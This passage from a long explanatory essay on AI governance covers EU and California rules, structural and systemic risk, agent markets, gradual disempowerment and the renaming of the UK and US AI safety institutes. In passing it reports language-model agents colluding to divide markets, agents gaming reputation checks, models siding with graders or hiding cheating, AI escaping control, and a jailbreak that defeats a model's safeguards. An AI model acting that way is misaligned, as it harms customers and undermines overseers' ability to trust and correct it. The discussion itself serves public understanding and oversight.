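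Another California law, SB 813, creates a class of government-approved outside auditors but doesn't require developers to hire them. In September 2026 the governor asked state agencies for recommendations on mandatory independent checks and on switches for shutting models down.

The EU also regulates uses. Its high-risk category includes AI for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as the National Law Review lists them, and the size of the model makes no difference. In December 2026 the rules stand as follows:

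| Rules | What brings them into play | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU bans on certain practices | The use, or what the system produces | In force since February 2025, with additions on 2 December 2026 |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | The model, with more duties above $10^{25}$ operations | In force since August 2025 |
| EU rules for high-risk uses | The purpose of the system | From December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices |
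| California's SB 53 | The model, above $10^{26}$ operations | In force since January 2026 |

The newest bans raise the problem of consent that Narayanan and Kapoor noticed. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the bans cover AI systems that generate sexual images of children, and systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent. A developer can train a model to always refuse to generate the first kind. For the second, the developer has to block all intimate images or check outside the model that the person agreed.

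Some uses fall between the two sets of rules. A hospital's triage assistant counts as high-risk because of its purpose. A general chatbot that people happen to ask about chest pain probably doesn't, because the category depends on the purpose its provider intends. The rules for large models are mainly about dangers on a much greater scale. Bean and colleagues studied general chatbots used in this way.

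The rules for high-risk uses were due in August 2026, but the EU postponed them, partly because the technical standards were not ready, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard appeared only in October 2026. Rules about uses need detailed standards for many kinds of work, whereas a compute threshold is a single number. Until December 2027, a company in the EU can therefore use AI to sort job applicants without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements, although the developer of the large model inside the software already has its own duties.

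## Harms from many AI systems together and from society's dependence on them

Rules about models and rules about uses both apply to one AI system at a time, but some harms come from many systems acting together. For example, a bank may use AI to sell shares as soon as prices start to fall. This protects the bank's clients if no other bank does the same, but if every bank does it, the sales push prices down further and trigger more sales. This happens even though each system does what its owner wants.

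Analysts usually divided the risks of AI into misuse, in which someone uses AI to do wrong, and accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) added structural risk, which comes from how AI changes incentives and institutions and can arise without a faulty system or a malicious user.

### Accidents, misuse and structure

One example is that AI could weaken nuclear deterrence. A country that can strike back after a nuclear attack has less reason to fear one, because a rival gains nothing by attacking first. Suppose the country keeps its missiles on ten submarines, and a rival has a 50% chance of locating each one. If these chances are independent, the probability that the rival finds all ten is $0.5^{10}\approx 0.1\%$. If AI helps the rival interpret its sensor data and raises the chance of locating each submarine to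 95%, the probability of finding all ten rises to $0.95^{10}\approx 60\%$.

The AI has worked as intended, and nobody has used it to attack anyone. But in a crisis, the first country now has a reason to fire its missiles before it loses them, and its rival has a reason to fire even sooner, so the AI can contribute to a war in which neither side uses AI weapons.

A more careful engineer might have prevented an accident, and the police might have stopped a criminal, but replacing a nervous general with a calmer one would help much less because the new general will face the same pressure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off. They admit that nobody knows how plausible the nuclear scenario is.

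Incentives also affect how people build AI. Before the Uber crash in Tempe, engineers had switched off the car's emergency brake because they feared oversensitive braking would make the car look bad compared with its competitors. The crash was an accident with a structural cause, so the three categories overlap.

The remedy for structural risk is usually a rule that binds all competitors. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, as evidence that countries can agree on such rules. Agreement is harder between countries than within one, because no higher authority can enforce an agreement between countries.

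### When 100 firms use the same system

Even firms that don't compete can endanger the public together by relying on the same AI. Suppose that 100 firms each use an AI system that fails on 1% of days. The average is one failure per day whether they use 100 different systems or a single one, but the failures fall very differently:

| | 100 different systems | Four systems, 25 firms each | One shared system |
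|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of firms failing per day | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Days with at least one failure | 63% | 4% | 1% |
| Days when all 100 fail | practically none ($0.01^{100}$) | one in 100 million | 1%, or three to four a year |

The first two columns assume that different systems fail independently.

If the firms are hospitals, one failure is manageable because the other 99 can each take a few extra patients. If all 100 fail at once, patients have nowhere to go. Suppose one failure does one unit of damage and the damage grows with the square of the number of failures, so ten failures are 100 times as bad as one. The average daily damage is then about 2 units with 100 different systems, 26 with four, and $0.01\times 100^2=100$ with one.

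A regulator who tests each hospital's system separately will measure a failure rate of 1% in all three cases and miss the difference. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore recommends testing across deployments that share models, tools or infrastructure. Buying from different suppliers may not be enough, since 100 different products can all depend on the same model or data centre.

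A shared system can still be the better choice if it is much more reliable, perhaps because its developer can afford more testing. If it failed on only 0.01% of days, the average damage would be 1 unit, less than with 100 different systems. But all the hospitals would still lose it at the same time about once in 27 years, so they would need a plan for such a failure.

### General intelligence from a network of agents

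In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind argue that safety research has concentrated on individual systems because researchers expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive as a single system from a single developer, who could test it, correct it and add safeguards before release. The team thinks AGI might instead appear first in a network of agents, none of which is generally intelligent by itself, and calls this the patchwork AGI hypothesis.

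A group of AI agents could produce a financial report that no single agent can produce alone. One agent divides up the work. A second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes and runs code to find trends. The first then combines the results. A network with enough agents and enough different skills might be able to do any task that people routinely do.

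Cost is one reason to expect this. Suppose a general agent costs $1 per task, while a specialist costs 10 cents and can handle 95% of tasks. A company with a million tasks would pay $1 million if it used only the general agent, but $145,000 if it used specialists for every task they could handle. New standards also let agents from different companies find and use one another's skills.

Tomašev and colleagues worry that nobody would notice the change. Developers test their own agents, but no one in particular owns the network. The network could also suddenly become much more capable if someone introduced a better program for distributing work among the agents. They suggest watching for tasks that only groups of agents can do and for clusters that stay in constant contact.

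The claim about research is fair for *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and for most training methods since, but less fair for the whole field. Critch and Krueger were already asking about interacting systems in 2020, and Tomašev and colleagues cite earlier work on the subject. Their hypothesis also relied partly on the weaknesses of individual agents in 2025, when most models could not finish software tasks that take a person three hours. Agents now often finish tasks that take a day or more, which makes it more likely that AGI will arrive as a single system. The argument from cost still holds. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, also argue theoretically that systems of cooperating agents are more efficient than a single learner, though a proof about idealized learners can't establish what companies will build.

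Networks of agents can do harm well before they amount to AGI. Suppose two shops each let an agent set the price of the same product, which costs each shop $6 per unit, and 100 customers a day buy from whichever shop is cheaper. If both charge $10, they split the customers equally and each earns $200 a day. An agent that cuts its price to $9 wins every customer and earns $300 that day. If its rival then starts a price war that brings both prices down to $7, each earns $50 a day. After two days the agent has earned $350, instead of the $400 it would have earned if both had stayed at $10. An agent that learns from experience may therefore keep the price high without communicating with its rival.

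AI agents can each serve their owners well and still harm customers by dividing up markets among themselves. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which language models did this although nobody had told them to collude.

### Rules for a market of agents

Tomašev and colleagues would have agents deal with one another inside a controlled market, where gates monitor every connection to the internet, the financial system and infrastructure. They propose four layers of defence: market rules, minimum standards for each agent, monitoring, and law. The market rules include:

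- *Charges for harm.* An agent that fills a shared database with near-copies of existing entries makes searches slower and less accurate for everyone. It would pay a fee that rises with the amount of repetition.
- *Audit records.* A ledger records the agents' decisions. Each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so anyone who alters an old entry breaks the chain. Overseers can then trace a harm back through a series of agents to the decision that caused it.
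- *Identity and reputation.* Every agent has a permanent identity linked to a legal owner, and agents that break trust lose access to the market.
- *Deposits.* An agent pays a deposit before it takes on a high-stakes task and loses the money if an independent AI overseer finds that it acted maliciously or negligently.
- *Circuit breakers.* The market slows down or stops when activity rises suddenly.

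Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the gates involve a trade-off. The market is only useful if it affects the outside world, but every connection to that world is also a way for harm to get out. People could approve the important actions, but a capable network might produce more requests than they could read.

Four layers are much safer than one only if they don't all miss the same dangerous actions. Tomašev and colleagues make this a condition of their argument, but it will be hard to meet if the traders, the judges and the overseers all run on the same model.

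Later work shows how much depends on the details. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, studied when reputation alone is enough to keep an agent honest. A good reputation attracts business, which the agent can lose by cheating, but it also brings larger jobs with more money to steal. In a simplified version of their model, cheating pays if

$$G>(V-V')+K+D,$$

where $G$ is the gain from cheating, $V$ the future profit under the old identity, $V'$ the future profit after starting again, $K$ the cost of starting again, and $D$ any deposit the agent loses. Suppose that $V$ is $20,000, $V'$ is $17,000 and $K$ is $500. Without a deposit, an agent profits by cheating on any job where it can steal more than $3,500. A deposit of $2,000 raises the limit to $5,500, but deposits also make honest work more expensive.

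The most effective change would be to reduce $V'$ by making it hard for a cheat to start again. If cheats could never return, the limit would be about $20,000 even without a deposit. This supports the rule that links every agent to a legal owner. Some blockchain markets let anyone create a new identity cheaply, so reputation gives much weaker protection there.

An agent's reputation can also mislead honest buyers. In *AgentReputation*, Chishti (2026) points out that agents can learn to satisfy the check that produces their score, skill at one task may not carry over to another, and some checks are far stricter than others. Chishti proposes keeping separate records for different kinds of work and including how the work was checked.

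In *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, Aiersilan and Savitt (2026) tested several of these rules in simulated markets. Strict rules cut total welfare by more than 40% without making the market safer. Charging agents for the harm their deals might do to others reduced welfare from +262 to −67, and the deals remained as harmful as before.

The formulas suggest why. A good deal gives the two agents who make it 2 units in total, while a bad one loses them 1 and harms others by 2. If a deal has a 60% chance of being good, the agents' combined expected gain is $0.6\times 2-0.4\times 1=0.8$, and the expected harm to others is $0.4\times 2=0.8$. If each agent has to pay for the whole harm, their combined expected gain becomes $0.8-2\times 0.8=-0.8$. A sensible agent would refuse the deal, but agents that follow fixed scripts make it anyway, so the charge takes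 their money without preventing any harm. In related experiments where the market could adapt, charges reduced harm and raised welfare. The simulation with strict rules also included an adversarial agent, but the one without rules did not, so a difference between their results doesn't show the effect of the rules alone.

*Institutional AI* builds directly on the DeepMind proposal. It adds a "governance graph" that sets out who may act, what others can observe, what an agent loses by each action, and how overseers record and review evidence. The aim is to make obeying the rules an agent's best choice whatever its goals are. Some evidence favours this over telling agents to behave. Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Microphysics*, report that an instruction not to collude may fail when collusion benefits the agents, while outside enforcement can reduce collusion.

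According to *The Market Is the Reward* (2026), the first live marketplaces for agents already combine agent testing with rules on registration, activity rates and failed deals. Recognizing a patchwork AGI is much further off. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), a plan for governing whole economies of agents, lists recognizing one among its remaining gaps.

### How people could lose influence gradually

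A well-run market of AI agents could still leave people with little say in what it produces. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could permanently deprive humanity of influence without a sudden takeover or any AI disobeying its owner. Its co-authors include Krueger and Ammann, who now directs Britain's Safeguarded AI programme.

The argument begins with why institutions serve people. One reason is that people deliberately control them through means such as voting, strikes and boycotts. A less visible reason is that institutions need people. In the United States, pay for work makes up about 60% of the economy, and consumers, who mostly earn their money by working, account for about 70% of spending. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

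AI could weaken a government's financial reason to educate children. Suppose a government spends $1 billion on schools, which eventually raises total wages by $5 billion. At a tax rate of 30%, it gets back $1.5 billion, so even a selfish government has a reason to fund schools. If AI does most of the work and the same schools raise wages by only $1 billion, the government gets back $300 million and loses money on education, even though children need it as much as before.

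Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to those of oil states, which depend less on taxing their citizens and are often less responsive to them. But Norway has large oil revenues and remains a democracy, probably because its democratic institutions were strong before it found oil. Dependence on taxpayers therefore seems to be one of several supports for democracy, and AI might weaken the others too. For instance, police could use AI surveillance to stop protests before they grew.

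These harms can occur even if nobody intends them and each AI system follows its instructions. A company replaces its accountants with AI because its competitors have done so, a ministry automates benefits to save money, and an army automates its drones because its enemies' drones react faster. In the milder outcome, people remain well off but no longer decide much. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford basic necessities.

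### Would people notice and stop it?

Even if people saw what was happening, they might struggle to stop it by voting. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the companies that gain from automation can use their new wealth to influence both voters and governments, as the tobacco industry did for decades. A country that limited AI might also fall behind others. These obstacles show that stopping the process would be difficult, but not that it would be impossible, since rich industries sometimes lose political fights, as the tobacco industry eventually did in many countries.

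Kulveit and colleagues argue that if governments shared out the wealth that AI creates, people would depend on the state for their income, while the state would depend less on them. Redistribution would solve the economic problem but make the political one more serious. Owning shares in AI companies might not protect people either. England's landowners began the industrial revolution with most of the country's wealth and still lost power to manufacturers.

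AI may make workers unnecessary even though earlier machines did not. Those machines took over particular tasks and left people to do more complicated ones, while AI may be able to do almost all mental work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If AI stayed poor at some essential jobs, the people who did those jobs would keep their bargaining power. The assumption of uninterrupted progress looks safer than it did in early 2025, but politics and costs could still slow the replacement of workers.

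Well-behaved AI systems might help people to prevent this, for example by explaining a new law or helping to organize a campaign. Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates that represent people's interests, and measures of how many decisions companies and governments leave to AI. But a shop owner who follows a delegate's advice to keep human staff will lose money if rival shops automate. The owner needs a rule that applies to all the shops, which no single loyal AI can impose. Kulveit and colleagues concede that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

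### Strengthening society

Several proposals try to reduce harm by changing society instead of AI. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue that controlling who has powerful AI gets harder as it becomes cheaper. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020 by one estimate, and two years later a company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. They compare adapting society to AI with climate policy, in which countries cut emissions but also prepare for the climate change that happens anyway.

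Society can adapt to harmful uses of AI through avoidance, defence and remedy. Suppose criminals plan 100 AI-assisted attacks on hospitals' power supplies. Avoidance makes attacks harder or riskier to attempt, for example through international agreements to prosecute attackers, and might prevent half of them. Defence makes attacks fail. If hospitals use AI to find and repair flaws in their software, 80% of the remaining 50 might fail, which leaves 10. Remedy limits the damage afterwards. If backup generators halve the damage from those 10, the total is equivalent to five successful attacks instead of 100. These measures work whichever model the criminals used.

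Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to keep adapting, which means identifying risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and measuring the results. They acknowledge that adaptation can be slow. Societies took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely known.

Narayanan and Kapoor also make resilience central in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations need time to reorganise their work around it. That would leave time to adapt. They oppose attempts to keep powerful AI in the hands of a few developers, partly because everyone would then depend on the same few models. They compare this to the 2000s, when computer worms spread widely because so many machines ran Windows. The example of 100 firms with one system involves the same danger. Their case is weaker if AI spreads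 faster than they expect, since institutions would have less time to learn.

Stephen Casper, in *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*, doubts that any technical achievement could be enough to make AI safe. Alignment would be enough only if AI caused no disasters through its wider effects on society and if everyone who controlled it were responsible. Casper gives the example of nuclear technology, which reliably produces electricity or destroys cities, as its users wish, so the remaining danger of nuclear war comes from politics. Casper therefore wants the field to focus on capable government agencies, transparency, accountability and preparation for disasters.

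One reader objected that alignment is still necessary, because even if people may ignore the rules of a high-security laboratory, somebody has to invent the laboratory first. Casper replied that alignment methods are probably good enough already. Evidence from 2026 counts against this, because o3 increasingly sided with its grader during training, and a Google model learned to hide more of its cheating. But Casper's main argument doesn't depend on this claim, since nuclear weapons show that a technology can do exactly what its users want and still endanger everyone.

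Another reader thought the institutional challenge would last a few decades at most, because AI much more intelligent than people could solve cooperation problems that people can't. Casper doubts that ordinary institutions will lose control in this way, and warns that people could use the prediction to justify harmful actions. Even if the prediction is right, institutions would have to survive those decades first.

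### Harm that nobody can reverse

A resilient society recovers from failures and learns from them. Speed limits and safety campaigns have made roads safer because society survived each crash and could study it. If a single AI system could kill everyone or take permanent control, society could not recover and learn from the failure. Bernardi and colleagues accept that some risks might do irreversible damage before society adapts.

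Irreversible harm also changes the lesson of the 100 firms. When each failure is small, the danger is that all the systems fail together, so it is safer to have many different ones. When one failure is enough to destroy everything, what matters is the chance that at least one system fails. In the example that happens on 63% of days with 100 different systems, but on only 1% with one. Suppose, more realistically, that 20 developers each have a 0.1% chance per year of causing an irreversible catastrophe. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe within 30 years is

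$$1-0.999^{20\times 30}\approx 45\%.$$

Anyone who believes numbers like these has a strong reason to prefer few developers and strict prevention.

This argument is strongest against remedy, which comes too late, but avoidance and defence act earlier. For example, secure software would leave an escaped AI fewer computers to take over, and companies that make DNA to order can refuse to produce a dangerous virus. But these measures would have to work every time, and nobody expects them to do that even against ordinary crime.

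The danger also remains when there are few developers, because a small group that controlled the only powerful AI could use it to take power permanently.

Gradual disempowerment is even harder to prevent, because there may be no single failure to stop. Thousands of decisions that each looked reasonable could together make it irreversible, so people would have to limit their dependence on AI while governments and companies still needed people.

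## What government AI safety institutes were set up to cover and why they were renamed

To limit society's dependence on AI, governments need to know what AI does and how it fails. In November 2023, Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute to provide this information. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and by November 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

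The institutes' founding promises and later research are better evidence of their work than their names alone, because ministers can rename an office without changing what its staff do.

### The British remit of 2023

Britain's institute grew out of a government taskforce on advanced AI. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, launched the institute at the end of the first international AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. He promised that it would explore all the risks, from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the unlikely but extreme case in which humanity loses control of AI.

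The founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave the institute three jobs: testing advanced AI systems, doing basic research, and sharing information. It would not be a regulator, and its tests would not certify any system as safe. The paper listed four subjects for testing:

- *Dual-use capabilities* are skills with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as those that could help somebody carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon.
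- *Societal impacts* include biased outputs, manipulation and loss of privacy.
- *System safety and security* concerns how well a system's safeguards hold up when somebody tries to get round them.
- *Loss of control* covers systems that deceive the people who run them or act without their permission.

The British government defined AI safety at the time as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, and whether physical, psychological, social or economic. This definition includes deliberate harms, such as a burglar using a robot to pick locks, that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had excluded.

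The institute covered less than this definition because it dealt only with advanced AI. It probably would not have covered a simple risk score like the one that led Dutch authorities to wrongly accuse thousands of families of fraud.

The institute's early work did cover bias. In its first findings, published in February 2024, it cited research in which an image generator produced mostly non-white faces when asked for "a poor white person". The report also covered misuse and AI agents that deceive people.

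### From "safety" to "security"

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The institute would focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and images of child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse of AI with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry.

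Kyle and the government described the change in three documents that do not quite agree: the press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*; a letter from Kyle (2025) to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee; and a ministerial statement, *AI Security Institute* (2025), on the UK Parliament's website.

| Document | Bias and free speech | The institute's work |
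|---|---|---|
| Press release, 14 February | The institute "will not focus on" them | The work "won't change", but it has a "renewed focus" |
| Letter, 24 February | The institute will not focus on them, and other programmes in Kyle's department deal with them | The new name "better reflects" the institute's focus |
| Statement to Parliament, 24 February | The work "doesn't centre on" them | The name reflects priorities the team has "always focussed on" |

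The claim that the institute's priorities hadn't changed is strongest in the statement to Parliament and doesn't appear in the letter. It is wrong about the remit, which included bias in 2023, but more plausible about what most of the staff did. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, also said that its focus had been on security from the start.

The research agenda that the institute published in May 2025 covers cyberattacks, dangerous biology and chemistry, crime, AI systems that act by themselves, AI's influence on people, and society's resilience, but bias is no longer a separate subject. The remedies it covers include safeguards against misuse, alignment, and "control", which means preventing an AI from doing damage even if it has bad goals.

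In the summer of 2025, the institute was still working on parts of its original remit. It launched a fund of more than £15 million for alignment research. It also published an experiment on political persuasion with almost 77,000 participants, which found that the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Misinformation, which Sunak had named alongside bias in 2023, was therefore still part of the institute's work.

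The institute's work changed less than its new name suggests. It stopped covering bias, started covering crime, and kept working on AI that escapes human control, which few people outside the field would call "security". In both the letter and the statement, Kyle warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users.

Britain's reason for changing the name is less clear. Kyle told Onwurah that the new name matched what the public expects of such a body. But the announcement came three days after a summit in Paris, where the US vice president, JD Vance, had told other governments that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The British government may have avoided the word "safety" to keep good relations with Washington, but no public document shows this.

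Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, worried about the renamed institute's new partners. The renamed institute was to work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory while AI companies were selling their models for military use. Khlaaf welcomed the possibility that it would investigate the dangers, such as adversaries extracting secret data from a model trained on that data, but warned that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could lead to such systems being approved too early. Khlaaf wanted evaluators who were insulated from partnerships with industry. The press release announcing the new name also announced a partnership between the British government and Anthropic.

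### The broad American remit

The US government's idea of safe AI was broader from the beginning. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 was about "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. MeriTalk's *White House Aims for AI Action Plan Within 6 Months* lists privacy, civil rights, and support for consumers and workers among the order's eight categories, alongside safety and security.

In London two days later, Vice President Kamala Harris announced the American institute, just before joining the British summit. She asked whether it isn't existential for an older person to lose a health plan because of a faulty algorithm, or for a woman to have an abusive partner threaten her with faked explicit photographs. Harris measured harm by its effect on one person's life, whereas Yudkowsky and Bostrom were concerned with humanity as a whole.

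Albergotti (2024) reported in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* that the American institute's mandate included nuclear weapons, privacy and workforce skills. Alondra Nelson, who had led work on a White House "AI Bill of Rights", defended this breadth, arguing that university researchers and companies' trust and safety teams had always used a broad definition and that Britain was the one trying to narrow it to technical problems with future systems.

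Yudkowsky told Albergotti that keeping AI from killing everyone and making banks' AI lend fairly were different projects that needed different names. Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, preferred to name each danger precisely, so that people worried about deepfakes would talk about deepfakes. Albergotti thought the same officials shouldn't work on both bioweapons and the ethnic diversity of generated images. He feared a political fight over the images would weaken the work on bioweapons.

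Events partly bore this out. A year later, British ministers distanced their institute from questions of bias and free speech, and the American government soon accused the previous administration of censorship. But Britain's institute had the narrower remit and dropped "safety" from its name first, so breadth alone doesn't explain the name changes.

The contrast was also greater in speeches than in the institutes' technical work. In November 2024 the two institutes published joint tests of one of Anthropic's models, covering its skills in biology, hacking and software development, and whether its safeguards could withstand attack. The tests did not cover health insurance or the surveillance of workers. Other agencies took on some of the broader work, and a small technical team will naturally start with what it can test.

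### From safety to standards

President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office in January 2025. Three days later, he issued an order, reproduced in the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, that told officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order.

In June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with companies, test models for "demonstrable" risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and look for hidden weaknesses in foreign AI. It was also to defend American companies against foreign rules the US government considered burdensome.

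Much of the testing continued, but with a new target. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. A safety institute could have published that result, but CAISI also compared the models' cost and performance and counted how often they repeated false or misleading claims that favoured the Chinese Communist Party.

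That last test examines the content of speech, which both governments had said they wanted these bodies to avoid. The American government therefore seems to have objected less to checking models for political slant than to the kinds of slant its predecessor had looked for.

### The order on "Super Intelligence"

Trump's dislike of the word "artificial" led to the next change. *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) traces it to July 2025, when he complained that AI is not artificial but "pure genius". He suggested "supreme intelligence" that December, polled his followers on social media in September 2026, and announced "Super Intelligence" to the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September.

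A week later he signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The order covers letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Trump published two pages of the order that also carried the signatures of six technology leaders, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Greg Brockman of OpenAI.

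The order keeps the existing legal definition of AI: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives people have set (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). A filter that predicts which emails are spam fits this definition, so it now counts as a Super Intelligence for federal agencies.

*Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, confirms that existing laws, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new definition to Congress. The summary also predicts problems if federal language diverges from the terms in state laws and international standards. It has already begun to diverge from California's, where the governor has ordered state agencies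 to keep writing "artificial intelligence".

The order removes a distinction that is useful in discussions of safety. A federal report on the risks of Super Intelligence could now be about superintelligence in Bostrom's sense or about software that sorts job applications. Giella reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has called on Congress to ban superintelligence, which under the order's definition would include spam filters.

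Federal agencies have followed the order unevenly. According to Giella, the State Department's page on a supply-chain programme begins with "Super Intelligence" and later uses "AI" four times. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance Super Intelligence for science, but six of the 12 projects it listed have "AI" in their names. The standards agency NIST now titles its page about AI, which dates from 2017, *Super intelligence*.

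CAISI, part of NIST, became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its full name no longer includes "AI" or "safety", whereas the British institute dropped only "safety" from its name.

### The American centre's independence

Leadership turnover has been a more serious problem for the centre than its name. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

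In November an Associated Press (AP) story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported that the centre still had no permanent leader. Two former officials told the AP anonymously that the government had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could change or suppress findings to please technology companies. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

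The centre had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. It still publishes some work, and on 24 November NIST invited comments on a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the extra help a person gets from AI, for example in making a weapon. The draft is a guide to testing, so it doesn't give the public any particular model's results.

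The Associated Press compares this with car safety, where federal researchers crash cars with dummies inside, publish the results and set national standards. AI companies voluntarily give the centre access to their models, but this does not lead to a federal safety standard. In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact but did not explain how the government would check on them.

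The evidence of White House influence is weak so far. It comes from two unnamed people, and nobody has shown that an official altered a finding. The unpublished reports are a clearer problem, because a hospital that wants to buy a model can't use test results it can't read, however independent the testers were.

### Summits without "safety"

The international meetings that began at Bletchley Park lost the word too:

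| Place and date | Name |
|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit |

At the Bletchley summit, the European Union and 28 countries, including the US and China, signed a declaration about the most capable models and the serious harm they might cause. The Seoul summit added innovation and inclusiveness to the agenda alongside safety. The Paris summit was mainly about investment, public benefits and access to AI, and Britain and the US did not sign its final statement. The summit in India was about development and what AI could do for poorer countries.

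The change of name seems to reflect a retreat from safety in the case of Paris. But the later meetings also included countries whose main worry was being left without AI. Those countries had less reason to attend a conference about the dangers of models being built elsewhere. Work on safety also continued under the new names. In Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, a more specific commitment than anything in the Bletchley declaration.

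National institutes formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which had ten members, including Japan, Kenya, Singapore and the European Union, when it first met in San Francisco in November 2024. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes the members' work but not its purpose, which suits a group whose members disagree about that purpose. Several member institutes, including Japan's and Canada's, still have "safety" in their own names.

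Measurement is easier to agree on, because two institutes can run the same test and compare results without agreeing on which risks are unacceptable. But choosing what to measure still involves deciding which harms matter, even if a network's name no longer refers to safety. A network makes such a decision if, for example, it tests whether models help with bioweapons but never tests them for bias.

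### How the International AI Safety Report sorts risks

The governments at Bletchley commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* to review the scientific evidence, and it has kept its title. Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the work on Scientist AI, chairs it. Editions appeared in January 2025 and February 2026. About 100 experts contributed to each, and some 30 countries nominated advisers. The report makes no policy recommendations.

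Both editions sort the risks of general-purpose AI by how the harm comes about. A criminal using a chatbot to write fraudulent emails is an example of malicious use, and a hospital's model misreading a patient's symptoms is a malfunction. If most hospitals depend on the same model and it fails everywhere at once, the risk is systemic, which is close to what Zwetsloot and Dafoe call structural.

| Group | Main subjects in 2025 | Main subjects in 2026 |
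|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content, manipulation of public opinion, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons | Fake content and crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons |
| Malfunctions | Unreliability, bias, loss of control | Unreliability, loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Jobs, unequal access to AI research, market concentration, the environment, privacy, copyright | Jobs, human autonomy |

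The first edition of the International AI Safety Report used "safety" broadly enough to cover both copyright infringement and human extinction, though it put them in different groups of risks. The second edition concentrates on risks that emerge at the frontier of AI's abilities. It no longer has separate chapters on bias, the environment, privacy and copyright. It keeps the chapter on jobs and adds one on human autonomy, which includes people's growing reliance on AI.

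The second edition therefore narrowed its scope in some of the same ways as the British institute, but political pressure isn't necessarily the reason. Bias is also a problem in older and simpler systems, which is a reason to leave it out of a report on frontier AI. The report still covers unemployment and dependence on AI, which a security agency wouldn't normally study.

The three groups sort risks by cause, so they don't show which risks deserve the most money. A malfunction can be as minor as a wrong film recommendation or as serious as a permanent loss of human control. The British institute instead selects risks by severity and covers serious ones from all three groups.

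### One Chinese word for both

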